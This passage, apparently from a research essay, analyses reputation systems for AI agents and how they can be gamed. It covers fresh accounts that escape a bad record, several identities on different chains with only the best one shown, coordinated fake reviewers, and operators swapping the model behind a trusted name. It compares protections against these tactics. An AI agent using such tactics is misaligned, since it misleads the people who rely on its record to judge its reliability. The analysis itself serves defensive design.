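A long record deters cheating only if the agent can't easily abandon it. Under the correction that mixes in a community average of 90%, an agent that has kept six of ten promises has a score of 75%, but a new account starts at 90%, so the agent gains by opening one. Starting every newcomer at the bottom removes this incentive, but it treats honest newcomers like cheats. Kerr notes that Trunits does this, because new sellers and the worst sellers both have no units. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Friedman and Resnick that, when agents can freely change names, no stable arrangement does better than making newcomers earn their reputations from the bottom.

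An agent can also keep several records and show only the best. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to extend ERC-8004, notes that an agent on five blockchains has five unrelated identities, each with its own reputation. If the agent makes 20 independent promises on each chain and has a 60% chance of keeping each one, its chance of keeping at least 15 is about 13% on a given chain and 49% on at least one of the five.

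Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers whose accounts shared an original source of money.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The method probably flags some unrelated people, since customers of the same exchange may receive their first coins from the same address. But many flagged groups also gave the same scores and labels to long series of agents, which is more typical of automated ratings.

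AI agents add another difficulty because an agent can change completely while keeping its name. Hu and colleagues describe an agent as a collection of replaceable parts, including its model, instructions, tools and memory. An operator can swap the model behind a trusted name, delete an agent with a bad record and start a fresh copy, or clone a trusted agent and modify the clone.

Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation can't work for language model agents, partly because a model doesn't suffer from a bad score or learn from it. This goes too far for services with a known operator, who loses business when the score falls and can replace the model, so the score can still influence behaviour. They accept that operators can bear the consequences today, but expect this to become harder as agents hire other agents or run without an owner. Limits such as Bazaar's don't require the agent to care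 about punishment.

Their objection is stronger when people use the score as a prediction. Suppose an operator has kept 196 of 200 promises, or 98%, then switches to a cheaper model and keeps 70%. After 20 more promises, the score will still be about 95%. Hu and colleagues propose tying an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that any change to its model, instructions, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation.

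A full reset limits how high an agent's score can get if the agent changes often. An agent that makes 50 promises a month and is updated monthly could never have a lower bound above 94%, even if it kept every promise. If saving a new memory also counts as a change, the agent would have to start again after almost every job. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open problem how finely to define a configuration. An evaluator could instead keep the old record but give it less weight after a major change. If the 200 earlier promises count as ten, the operator's score falls to 79% after the same 20 promises.

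### How the designs compare

| Design | Splitting | Padding | Bundling | Correlated promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of jobs | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it | Agent can still rely on one event |
| Random sample by value | No gain | Little gain | Little protection | Some protection if the sample is small |
| Credit for value delivered | No gain if measured at the end | Little gain | Little gain | Measures benefit but overstates reliability |
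| Trunits | No gain | Slow and costly | Depends on the buyer's judgment | Limits how much is pending at once |
| Bazaar and *AgentValve* | No gain | Little gain | Depends on the buyer's judgment | Limits losses at any one time |
| Separate records | No protection | Prevents it between categories | No protection | No protection |
| Caps | Limits the gain | Limits the gain | Little protection | Helps if one cap covers the whole group |
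| Lower bounds | Can increase the gain | Can increase the gain | No protection | Misleading unless adjusted for correlation |
| Several periods | No protection | No protection | No protection | Makes lucky gambles less likely to win |
| Joint scoring with matching charges | No gain for a typical agent | No gain for a typical agent | Works if the evaluator knows the chance of passing | Works if the evaluator knows the links |

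These protections burden newcomers in different ways. A newcomer can take a fixed test immediately, but under Trunits it needs a loan of units, a broker or some other way to make its first sale. Bazaar lets a newcomer have friends vouch for it or put up a refundable deposit, whereas *AgentValve* charges new providers a nonrefundable fee. With a lower bound, keeping ten promises out of ten gives a score of only 74%, and judging over eight quarters takes two years.

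Honest milestones can also lose credit. A fixed list includes only the milestones the evaluator thought of, and a cap may cut off credit for a long project with many useful stages. The version of Trunits that carries the whole balance forward would wipe out the balance of an agent that delivered a useful copy of the data but then failed to switch the staff over. Credit for value delivered works best for such an agent, because the company can credit the copy without counting it as a completed migration.
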